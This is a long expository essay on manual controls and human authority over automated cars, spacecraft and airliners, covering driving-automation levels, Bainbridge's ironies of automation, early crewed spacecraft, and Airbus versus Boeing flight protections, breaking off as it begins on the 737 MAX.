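# Physical manual controls and human authority over automated vehicles and machines

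## What manual controls do and what authority over a machine means

A manual control is a physical device through which a person commands a machine directly, such as a steering wheel, a pedal, a pilot's stick, a lever or a stop button. For most of the history of powered machines, the machines were useless without manual controls, so nobody had to justify including them. Once a machine can drive, fly or run itself, its designers can choose whether to keep the manual control, and people disagree about what they would lose without it.

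In 2026 the disagreement is mostly about cars. By August Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, was charging for rides in Las Vegas in vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Mint's *Amazon's toaster-shaped robotaxis are hitting the road*. Tesla began charging for rides in Austin in its two-seat Cybercab, which normally has neither, on 3 September, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. Such vehicles are still the exception. Waymo, the market leader, had roughly 4,000 vehicles in August against about 100 for Zoox, and it adds its technology to existing models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Those models keep their wheel and pedals, as do nearly all cars on sale to private buyers. The Cybercab, which Tesla offered to invited customers in November, is the first car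 without a wheel and pedals that the public can buy, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026).

Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, thinks an autonomous vehicle does not really need a steering wheel. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objects that Zoox gave no data to support its promises. Both views appear in KIRO 7's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*. They are compatible because a wheel might be useless in a car that drives well, even if the company has not shown that the car does so.

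### The levels of driving automation

How much a driver needs the steering wheel depends on how much of the driving is automated. The industry describes the degree of automation using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The steps from Level 2 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 4 are the ones that matter for manual controls.

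At Level 2 the car both steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road. The online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* describes anyone who has to pay attention as still driving. The system must also disengage immediately when the driver asks, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*.

At Level 3, an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, also monitors the road. The person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may stop monitoring the road but must respond in good time when the system signals for a takeover, in which a human in the vehicle resumes the driving task. *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a feature for slow, dense motorway traffic. When the jam clears or a snowstorm arrives, the car alerts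 the driver to resume driving.

Level 4 removes the need for that reply. The ADS works only under stated conditions, and if it cannot continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition (a stable stop), whether or not anyone responds. This is the first level at which a designer can remove the wheel without removing something the safety plan depends on. The Alliance's guide describes the Level 4 driver as someone who "is not allowed to intervene". That is the trade group's own interpretation, and it wrongly assumes that the technology determines whether a driver may intervene.

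The levels describe the role a system's design assigns to people, which may differ from what people do. In SAE International's example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels at different times. According to Tesla's guide for emergency crews, as reported by UA.News, Cybercabs with a wheel and pedals are usually engineering or test vehicles and run at Level 2.

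### Four jobs of a manual control

People may want to keep the steering wheel for different reasons. The most familiar is that if the automation fails, somebody can keep driving or at least get the car off the road. Level 3 automation depends completely on this backup.

A control can also let a person veto what the automation is doing. This is called an override, a human command that replaces or cancels the automation's action, and a person may want one even when nothing is broken. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a Level 2 system. One user kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to overrule any sudden braking, and said this was why they felt very safe.

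Manual controls also give feedback. A driver feels through the wheel how well the tyres grip, and through the pedal how hard the brakes are working. The automation can also use pressure on the wheel as evidence that a person is holding it, and a carefully designed system waits for that evidence before handing over control.

Finally, a control shows who is operating the machine. A steering wheel marks one seat as the driver's, so passengers, police and insurers know whose actions to examine when something goes wrong.

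The four jobs are easy to confuse because one device has usually done them all, but a device can do some without the others. A stop button gives a passenger a veto but no backup, since it cannot move a car off a railway crossing. An automatic pull-over provides some backup without giving the passenger a veto. A disconnected steering wheel would still work as a sign, but it would be dangerously misleading.

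The value of each job also depends on who is supposed to benefit. A driver has a licence, a forward-facing seat and some idea of what the car was doing a moment ago. A passenger may have none of these. In a Zoox, the seats face each other and riders use touchscreens to control the temperature and music, according to Infobae's *Uber permite pedir robotaxis de Amazon en Las Vegas sin costo extra* (2026). Such a passenger mostly needs a way to request a stop, which the automation then carries out in its own way, because a child or a sleepy tourist could do little with a brake pedal. A firefighter needs to move an unfamiliar and possibly empty car immediately. Tesla's solution for the Cybercab is to let emergency workers identify themselves to a camera on the car's pillar and then move it by touchscreen.

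CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the 2021 revision of the SAE scale distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person directs a vehicle that cannot work out how to proceed, but the vehicle still does the driving. In remote driving, a person does all the driving from elsewhere, so SAE does not count it as automated driving. Remote driving can restore the human backup that a car without a steering wheel lacks, although the remote driver cannot feel the road.

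### Authority, ability and responsibility

Discussions of who is "in control" often confuse authority, ability and responsibility. Authority is permission for a person or machine to make certain decisions, and the designer or the law usually sets it before the trip begins. Ability is the capacity to make and carry out those decisions in time, which includes perception, skill and tools. Responsibility means having a duty beforehand and that one can be blamed afterwards.

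Being able to control a vehicle is separate from being allowed to control it and from being held responsible if something goes wrong. Suppose a licensed driver, alert and sober, is riding in the back of a robotaxi that still has a steering wheel. She could drive it, but the company forbids her to touch the wheel, and nobody will blame her if it crashes. That evening she falls asleep in her own car with a Level 3 feature running. She is allowed to take the wheel at any time and will be held responsible if she ignores a request to take over, but she can't respond to one while asleep.

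In this example, a company rule against touching the wheel takes away her authority to steer, which somebody could give back in an emergency. Removing the wheel also takes away her ability to steer, because she no longer has any way to use her skill.

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have a rule of thumb that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. The clearest violation is a machine that does all the driving while a human keeps all the blame. Other violations are deliberate. For example, an emergency system may brake because the driver would react too slowly, but its designers may still let the driver cancel the braking because the law requires it. This gives the driver final authority, the power to prevail when person and machine command different things, in the situation where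 the driver is least able to use it well.

### Bainbridge's ironies

An operator's ability to control a machine manually also fades without practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) worked out the consequences for chemical plants and aircraft flight decks, and the argument applies to any machine that relies on a person to take over when needed.

It begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The designer's own mistakes then cause trouble in operation. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, with little thought given to how anyone will manage them. These nearly always include watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

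People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, yet they ask a person to check its decisions.

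Taking over manual control is harder still. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects around the target. Operators lose this timing without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over. They cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They also lack a picture of the current state of the process. Operators in manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. Takeovers also happen when something has already gone wrong, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

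The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The first generation of automated plants may also look safer than it is, because its operators learned the work by hand. Much the same may be true of automated cars, since most of their present owners learned to drive before cars could do it for them.

Bainbridge saw that operators' skill matters to their status as well as to safety. In one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual, even though there was no fault to deal with. Their job was boring but very responsible, and running the plant was the part that required skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the human factors profession, which tends to treat variation in human performance as a defect to engineer away, although few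 of its remedies would work without people who adapt.

This argument partly supports keeping people at the controls. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is unrealistic. But the same paper recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Level 4 relies on the fact that a car, unlike an aircraft in mid-air, can usually stop, though stopping in a fast lane is neither simple nor safe. The argument is therefore strongest against Levels 2 and 3, which still keep a person in reserve.

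How far Bainbridge's argument applies to driving is partly an empirical question. Bainbridge relied on vigilance research from 1950 and on comparisons of plant operators. A driver needs a smaller picture of the situation than a plant operator but has only seconds to form it, a problem since measured in experiments on takeover times. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to the argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology to look for where the ironies persisted.

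### Meaningful human control

A person at the controls may be unable to use them, so having someone there is not enough to call a machine controlled. The concept of meaningful human control came from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners wanted humans to keep control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) set out two necessary conditions for such control.

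The first is tracking. The system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. It has to do so robustly, so that if the reasons or facts had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies correctly, but which researchers found was relying on the snow in the background. A car that gave way to pedestrians only because it had learned to slow at painted crossings would fail in the same way.

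The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The condition is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who is in no state to make decisions at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink.

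Neither condition requires a steering wheel, and having one does not guarantee that a car meets both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being "in the loop" is enough, since a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They also accept control from a distance by engineers, lawmakers and even road builders. For example, a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might stay under meaningful control if it had its own lane. They describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while its commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same gap exists between the programmers of a Level 2 car and its owner, who accepts responsibility for the car but overestimates it.

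The account does not settle whose reasons count when a passenger wants to stop at once but the traffic rules forbid it, and a system that faithfully serves bad purposes can pass both tests. Its proponents acknowledge both limitations. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) finds that the concept still does not give engineers explicit enough guidance, and proposes principles that cover the driver and more distant influences, such as designers and regulators.

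Drivers seem to weigh the veto separately from tracking. Suryana and colleagues counted 26 remarks in which Tesla users described the car's braking and said they felt safe. In seven of these, the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Some of those drivers said they felt safe anyway because they could take over quickly, an ability the interviews did not test. The numbers are small, and the interviewees were volunteers from social media.

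## Manual controls in the first crewed spacecraft

Around 1960, Soviet and American engineers each built a spacecraft that could fly a whole mission by itself, and then had to decide what the person inside should be able to do. Neither side knew how well anyone could function in space, as Valentina Ponomareva, a historian who had trained as a cosmonaut, points out in *Computing in the Soviet Space Program*. The two sides chose differently, with 4 switches on the control panel of the Soviet Vostok and 56 on that of the American Mercury, according to Gerovitch in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*.

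### Vostok's code lock

Vostok was automatic partly because it had to be able to fly without a crew. In 1958 one group of Soviet designers was pushing for an automatic reconnaissance satellite, which the military wanted, while Konstantin Feoktistov's group wanted to put a person in orbit. Feoktistov used a bureaucratic trick to get approval, promising that the crewed ship could double as a spy satellite. Some officials were suspicious and asked who would talk over the radio on a ship carrying cameras, but the plan went through. The designers started on the manual controls only after they had finished designing the automatic ones.

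Designers themselves usually give a different reason: Soviet rockets could lift a 4.5-ton ship, against less than 2 tons for American rockets, so Soviet ships had room for duplicate automatic equipment. Gerovitch replies that the designers could have spent the spare weight on better manual controls, and finds it more puzzling that Vostok had manual controls at all. They let the cosmonaut do only two things in an emergency: turn the ship to the correct attitude (the direction it points) and fire the retrorocket, which slows the ship so that it falls out of orbit. Boris Raushenbakh, whose department designed the controls, wanted the cosmonaut to be convinced that he could get home even if the automatic system and the ground equipment both failed. Gerovitch considers this reassurance the controls' most important purpose.

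The designers also worried about what a cosmonaut might do with the controls. Feoktistov told the cosmonauts that automatic systems would do all the work, to avoid accidental human errors. The chief designer, Sergei Korolev, wanted Yuri Gagarin to look at the equipment and touch nothing. Some feared that a pilot might go mad in orbit. Nine days before Gagarin's flight, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked how a cosmonaut would hold up psychologically, and Korolev had to give his personal assurances.

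The designers put a lock with a three-digit code on the manual orientation system. According to the Daily Herald, they reasoned that anyone who could enter the code must be sane enough to operate the ship. The lock in effect made Gagarin's authority depend on a small proof of his ability. It was a weak test, because someone could enter three digits correctly and still make a terrible decision.

They then argued about how to give Gagarin the code. According to *Red Star in Orbit*, an older account, the doctors wanted to radio it to him if the autopilot failed, and Korolev objected that the radio was more likely to fail than the autopilot. Gerovitch also describes a debate over the radio, but disputes the idea that doctors were responsible for the automation. The leading physician wanted Gagarin to have more to do. In the end, the designers put the code in a sealed envelope in the cabin.

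Gagarin's colleagues did not rely on the envelope either. According to The Moscow Times (2011), an engineer named Ivanovsky whispered the code, 1-2-5, to Gagarin while escorting him to the capsule, and Gagarin smiled and said his instructor had already told him. Gagarin never needed the code and spent the flight of 12 April 1961 monitoring and reporting. Later Vostok crews tested the manual attitude control and found that it worked.

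### Mercury's window and hand controller

The seven Mercury astronauts were test pilots, and other pilots taunted them about becoming "spam in a can", as Spitzmiller recounts in a review of David Mindell's book *Digital Apollo*. The astronauts had some direct effect on the design of the cockpit, hatch and window through the engineering specialties NASA assigned them, according to *Seven Astronauts-In-Training*. John Glenn took the cockpit layout and Virgil Grissom the control systems.

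The cosmonauts had no such influence, because the Air Force trained them while a separate ministry built the ships. According to Gerovitch's *Construction of the Soviet Cosmonaut*, the designers refused their request for manual control of the backup parachute. The Americans made the same request, and on Mercury the astronaut could release the main parachute by hand, drop it if it failed, and open the second one.

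Alan Shepard, the first American in space, had a small porthole to his left. Hammack's *Spacecraft and Flight Plan for the Mercury-Redstone 4 Flight* reports that engineers added a large window in front of the pilot for the next flight, Grissom's in July 1961, because the astronauts had requested it. A pilot who could see the horizon could tell which way the capsule was pointing without instruments. By the last Mercury flight, NASA trusted the window enough to remove the periscope.

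The astronaut turned the capsule with a hand controller, which could command the thrusters in several ways. One of the manual systems had jets separate from the autopilot's, so a pilot could keep control if the automatic jets failed, or steer about one axis while the autopilot handled the other two. Robert Voas, who ran the astronauts' training, insisted in 1961 that the astronaut was "not a mere passenger". This mattered to test pilots because having control let them practise their profession rather than serve as experimental subjects.

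NASA also had engineering reasons for adding manual controls. According to *Machine-Rating the Men*, Mercury's developers had lost much of their faith in automatic equipment by the middle of 1960 because of the trouble it had given them. McDonnell, which built the capsule, catalogued the capsule's probable failures on punch cards and found that over a third would not show up on any instrument or warning light. A person might still notice them from an odd smell, sound or vibration. Since the astronauts' pride and the engineers' reliability estimates favoured the same design, it's hard to say how much each contributed.

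### The controls in use

Glenn's orbital flight, in February 1962, was the first on which an astronaut's manual control made much practical difference. About an hour and a half after lift-off, a small thruster that turned the capsule left stopped working properly. Glenn switched back and forth between automatic and manual control until it worked again, but then the thruster for turning right failed for the rest of the flight. These faults did not threaten Glenn's life, but if nobody had been aboard, the autopilot would have kept using its large thrusters and run through its fuel, and NASA would have had to end the flight early.

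Scott Carpenter flew next, in May. After reaching orbit, he turned the capsule around by hand using 1.6 pounds of fuel, while the autopilot had used 5.8 pounds for the same manoeuvre on Glenn's flight. During the return, the horizon sensor was wrong by about 20 degrees, so Carpenter had to take over to point the capsule for the retrorockets. He ran two manual systems at once, which burned a lot of fuel, and landed some 250 miles off course after various delays, according to Ganssle, another reviewer of Mindell's book.

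Some people at the time took Carpenter's flight as proof that a spacecraft needs a pilot, and others loudly blamed him for flying badly. I don't think these judgements conflict.

The faulty sensor would have pointed the capsule the wrong way, so someone had to intervene, but Carpenter wasted fuel doing it. Poor preparation was partly to blame. Carpenter received his flight plan late, and major revisions continued almost until launch day, whereas the next pilot, Walter Schirra, got his nearly 60 days ahead, according to *Climax of Project Mercury*. Engineers also gave later capsules a switch that locked out the large thrusters to prevent pilots from firing them by accident.

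Gordon Cooper's flight in 1963 is the best American evidence for manual controls. Late in the flight, which lasted about 34 hours, a relay wrongly put the autopilot into re-entry mode, and then the autopilot lost power. Cooper's attitude indicators had also failed, but he still had the window and dials showing how fast the capsule was turning. He used stars and clouds to keep the capsule lined up during its last pass over the night side of the Earth. He then fired the retrorockets by hand and held the capsule steady, shading his eyes with his left hand to read the dials against the glare. He also damped the capsule's swaying by hand on the way down. He set off a large thruster by mistake, and at peak deceleration the force pulled his arm off the controller, but he landed accurately.

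NASA concluded that Cooper's capsule would not have re-entered successfully without him, and that of the four crewed orbital flights only Schirra's would have gone normally with nobody aboard. This comparison gives the pilots a little too much credit, because NASA might have installed more backup equipment, as the Soviets did, if it had meant the capsule to fly empty.

In March 1965, the Soviet spacecraft Voskhod 2 needed a pilot despite its backup equipment. As the two-man crew prepared to come home, an error in the automatic system's mathematical model made the system shut down the engines that turned the ship, which also blocked the retrorocket. Manual orientation was the only option left, so ground control ordered the crew to do it.

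The manual controls worked, but the designers had made them very hard to use. To fit new equipment into the cabin, they had moved the optical sight and hand controller to the left of the commander's seat. To reach them, Pavel Beliaev had to unstrap, take off his helmet and lie across both seats, while Alexei Leonov crouched below and held him by the torso so that he would not float in front of the sight. Both men then had to return to their seats to balance the ship before firing the retrorocket, which delayed the firing by 30 or 40 seconds. They overshot, landed in thick forest and spent two nights in the snow before rescuers arrived. The investigators at first criticised both the cabin design and the crew's breaches of the rules, but later agreed to drop one criticism in exchange for dropping the other.

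The next Soviet ship, Soyuz, gave its crews more manual functions, with mixed results. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2023) includes Gerovitch's account of these flights. On Soyuz 1, in 1967, Vladimir Komarov corrected the ship's attitude by a method invented during the flight. The automatic parachute release then failed, and Komarov, who had no manual override, died when the ship hit the ground. The following year Georgii Beregovoi, an experienced test pilot, misread the indicators on another ship and failed to reach it under manual control. He complained that the controller was too sensitive, and the controls differed from those in the simulator. The pilot on the next attempt, which succeeded, had practised 800 simulated dockings.

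Only four crewed Mercury flights reached orbit, and Cooper's flight and Voskhod 2 are the clearest cases in which manual controls got a crew home. These cases show that the controls had a practical use, but they are far too few to estimate how often a pilot would make things better or worse. The pilots were also exceptionally well trained, and Cooper could line up the capsule well before firing the retrorockets.

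### Apollo 11 and Mindell's argument

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, argues that safety and efficiency only partly explain how spacecraft designers divided the work between pilot and computer. He says the pilots' professional identity and the public's wish to see people, rather than machines, reach the Moon also mattered. According to WorldCat's summary, his book *Digital Apollo* starts from the fact that the commander took control from the computer in all six Moon landings.

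Mindell also sets out the argument in a chapter of the NASA volume. American test pilots of the 1950s had watched engineers build missiles that flew without pilots, and worried that spacecraft would do the same. In 1960 Neil Armstrong and several colleagues used simulations to argue that a pilot could steer a Saturn rocket off the launch pad, and warned that a pilot who merely rode along would be "very expensive cargo". They lost the argument, and Mindell grants that there was a good technical case against them.

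Computers did most of the flying in Apollo, including the launch, the trip to the Moon, the entry into lunar orbit, the return and the re-entry. The astronauts handled docking and the lunar landing, both with a computer's help. The crew's job titles support Mindell's view. NASA originally called the three crew members "Pilot", "Co-pilot" and "Systems Engineer", then changed the titles to "Commander", "Command Module Pilot" and "Lunar Module Pilot". The new titles made all three sound like fliers, although the Lunar Module Pilot would fly the lander only as a backup.

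The Apollo lunar landing was only partly manual. Ragsdale's *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* describes the three ways that designers had planned to finish it. Program 65 was fully automatic. In Program 66, the pilot tilted the lander to control its horizontal movement, while the computer ran the throttle. The pilot set the rate of descent with a switch, and each click changed it by one foot per second. Program 67 gave the pilot the throttle as well, but NASA abandoned it before Apollo 11 because simulations showed that it was too much work for the pilot.

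On 20 July 1969, Armstrong saw that the automatic descent was heading for a field of boulders around a large crater. At about 700 feet he took over control of the lander's attitude and flew it across the crater. At about 400 feet he clicked the descent switch, which started Program 66, and landed with that program with about 40 seconds of propellant left. Armstrong chose the landing place, steered towards it and decided how fast to descend, while the computer worked the throttle. His joystick sent commands to software, which fired the thrusters, an arrangement now called fly-by-wire.

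The mission report, reprinted by History Moments (2011), confirms that the automatic descent would have ended among the boulders, and Ragsdale thinks the lander would probably have crashed. But the commander could also move the landing target during the approach by tilting the joystick, and the computer would then fly to the new spot. The boulders therefore show that the lander needed a person to see and judge the landing site, but they are weaker evidence that it needed a person to fly it manually. No crew ever tried the fully automatic landing, and NASA eventually deleted the program to free memory.

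During Apollo 11's descent, the computer raised alarms because it was receiving more radar data than it could process. The press reported a software bug, while MIT's engineers pointed out that the astronauts had left on equipment that was overloading the computer. The alarms distracted the crew but did not disrupt the automatic guidance. NASA nonetheless told a simpler story, in which a skilled pilot overcame fallible automation. In Mindell's view, landing by hand let the agency and the public see the flights as a human accomplishment.

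Pilots also landed the Space Shuttle manually. It had an automatic landing system, but no crew used it to touch down in 135 flights. On the third flight, the crew left it on until the Shuttle was about 125 feet up and then switched to manual control. According to Ragsdale, this resulted in a severe pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's own corrections keep the craft swinging.

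## Who has the final say in an airliner: Airbus, Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has fly-by-wire controls like those of Armstrong's lunar lander, and its software stops pilots from exceeding certain limits. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, followed in 1995. Its software discourages pilots from exceeding the limits but lets them do it. Pilots and engineers have argued ever since about which company was right.

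### How fly-by-wire works

In older airliners, cables run from the pilot's controls to the machinery that moves the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that turn the aircraft. Fly-by-wire replaces the cables with electrical signals that pass through computers. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators, the BEA, describes the system on the Airbus A330. The pilot moves a sidestick, a small joystick beside the seat, which sends a signal to the flight control computers. The computers calculate where each surface should go to produce what the pilot asked for, and actuators move it there.

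Engineers call the rules for this calculation control laws. In the A330's "normal law", pulling the stick back commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, rather than a position for a panel on the tail. The people on board feel load factor as g, and at 2 g they feel twice as heavy as usual. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft more or less keeps flying the way it was going.

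The computers can only do this with good data. The A330 takes three airspeed measurements at once, and the primary computers normally use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the rest. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers cannot determine which is right, so they switch to "alternate law", which has fewer protections. In "direct law", the most basic mode, the stick sets the position of the control surfaces and there are no protections.

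The protections keep working after any single system failure, according to Airbus (2023), but certain combinations of failures remove some or all of them. This is sensible, because a computer with bad data shouldn't overrule a pilot. It also means pilots tend to lose the protections when something else has already gone wrong.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Normal law limits how far the nose can point up or down, how steeply the aircraft can bank, its load factor, its speed and its angle of attack, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. In normal law the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back.

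The load limit is 2.5 g with the flaps retracted. One reply in *A320 Flight control laws question* (picollo, 2008), a thread on a pilots' forum, says the A330's bank limit is 67 degrees and that the aircraft will stay at that angle for as long as the pilot holds the stick over. This is consistent with the load limit, because the load factor in a level turn is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, or about 2.56 g at 67 degrees. An aircraft banked much more steeply could not hold its height without exceeding the load limit.

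Boeing's approach, which Airways magazine calls "command, don't constrain", gives the 777 soft limits that the pilot can override. Past about 35 degrees of bank, the computers push back on the control wheel, but the pilot can keep rolling by pushing harder. Near the load limit, warnings go off and the controls get heavier, but a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can still pull 5 g if necessary, according to Aviation Today (1999).

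Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who evaluated aircraft for the US Air Line Pilots Association, argued for soft limits by joking that more than 3.8 g may damage the structure, but hitting the ground damages it more. His figure comes from the certification rules, which require an airliner to carry its limit load, 2.5 g, without lasting damage and one and a half times that load, 3.75 g, without breaking. Of the two manufacturers, only Boeing lets pilots use the reserve of strength between these loads.

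The case for hard limits is that few pilots would make good use of the extra performance available beyond them. A frightened Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will deliver roughly the best climb the aircraft can safely make. A Boeing pilot has to judge by feel how hard to pull, and may pull too gently or stall the aircraft.

People who want pilots to be able to exceed the limits often cite China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when an engine failed. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The captain pulled it out of the dive at up to 5 g and landed in San Francisco with everyone alive.

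The people aboard the 747 might still have survived with a 2.5 g limit, because the aircraft recovered with roughly 10,000 feet to spare and 5 g was only the peak. The recovery would have needed a lot more height, though. At the bottom of a dive, an aircraft flies a curve of radius v²/(g(n − 1)), where v is its speed and n its load factor. At the same speed, that radius is about 2.7 times as large at 2.5 g as at 5 g.

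A bigger problem with the example is that a working hard limit on bank would probably have stopped the 747SP from rolling over, so the crew would not have needed to pull 5 g. The aircraft had conventional controls with no limits of either kind. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* found that the captain had been preoccupied with the engine, had failed to watch the flight instruments and had relied too much on the autopilot.

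### Qantas 72: a protection that acted on false data

Hard limits depend on accurate measurements. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330, Qantas Flight 72, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data units, which supply the computers with measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack, began sending out brief false values, or spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011) says the unit was probably attaching the label for one measurement to the number for another.

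Airbus had planned for a faulty unit. The computers compared all three angle-of-attack readings and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled single spikes very well, but the designers had missed that a second spike could arrive 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers started using new readings again. The computers then treated a wildly high angle of attack as real and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

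The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The autopilot had disconnected two minutes before the first dive, so the pilots were nominally flying by hand. But the flight control computers keep working when the autopilot is off, and a pilot cannot overrule them by pulling harder on the sidestick.

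The crew recovered each time, diverted to Learmonth and landed safely. The ATSB considered a worse outcome from this flaw very unlikely, and knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm. With one failure that caused injuries in 28 million hours, the protection wouldn't have to prevent many stalls to be worth having, but accident reports can't show how many it has prevented because those flights landed normally.

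### Air France 447 and the unlinked sidesticks

Airbus and Boeing also disagreed about how the two pilots' controls should be connected. On a Boeing the two control columns are linked, so when one pilot pulls, the other column moves too. The second pilot can see and feel what the first is doing, and tell by the resistance if they are working against each other. Airbus's sidesticks move independently. If both pilots move their sticks, the computers add the two signals together, up to the maximum for one stick, and a warning alerts them to the double input. Either pilot can press a button to cut out the other's stick.

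Independent sticks save weight and leave a clear view of the instruments, and the button lets one pilot quickly take over if the other collapses onto the controls. But each pilot's stick is on the outer side of the cockpit and gives no sign of what the other pilot is doing.

Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. At 2:10:05 a.m., while the captain was resting, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law. The aircraft was flying normally and a blockage like this usually clears within a minute or two, so the pilots would have been fine if they had done very little.

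Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up and kept it up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed as it gained height, and within a minute it was stalling. The other co-pilot noticed the climb from the instruments, not from the sidestick, and told him to go down. The BEA notes that one pilot cannot easily observe the other's sidestick inputs, especially at night and in cloud. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

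About 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the second co-pilot announced that he was taking control and pressed the button to give his sidestick priority. The first co-pilot immediately took priority back without saying anything, and the BEA could not explain why. The captain returned at about this time. None of the three ever said that the aircraft had stalled, although it fell for another two and a half minutes with its wings meeting the air at an angle of 35 degrees or more.

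The stall warning made things worse. Its designers had set it to stop when all the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, because angle-of-attack readings are unreliable at such low speeds. The stalled aircraft's measured speeds repeatedly crossed that threshold. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back on. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

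He may also have thought that an Airbus could not stall. That would have been true in normal law, but the aircraft had changed to alternate law. The other co-pilot had read out the change, but the BEA doubts that the flying pilot understood what it meant. He also got no warning from the feel of the stick. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot usually has to pull harder and harder to reach a stall, whereas an A330 in alternate law can slow down and stall with nobody touching the stick.

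A pilot writing in Smithsonian Magazine considers the unlinked sidesticks a major contributor to the crash. Linked columns would surely have helped, since the captain would have seen a column pulled back when he walked in, but it is less clear that they would have saved the aircraft. The second co-pilot knew they were climbing and said so, but many failure messages distracted him, and none indicated that the speed readings were unreliable. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, an example of the fading skill that Bainbridge described.

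The crash of Air France 447 reflects badly on both philosophies. Airbus's hard limit on angle of attack would have prevented the stall, but it stopped working when the aircraft lost its speed data. The pilots then had the full authority that supporters of soft limits want them to have, and they held the aircraft in a stall until it hit the sea.

### The 737 MAX: controls that could not stop the trim

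The Boeing 737 MAX is an updated version of a 1960s design, and its pilots mostly fly it through linked columns and cables. These manual controls did not guarantee the pilots authority when the software went wrong. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, because software repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots could not keep it up.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they make the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this and satisfy the certification rules. MCAS acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack seemed too high.

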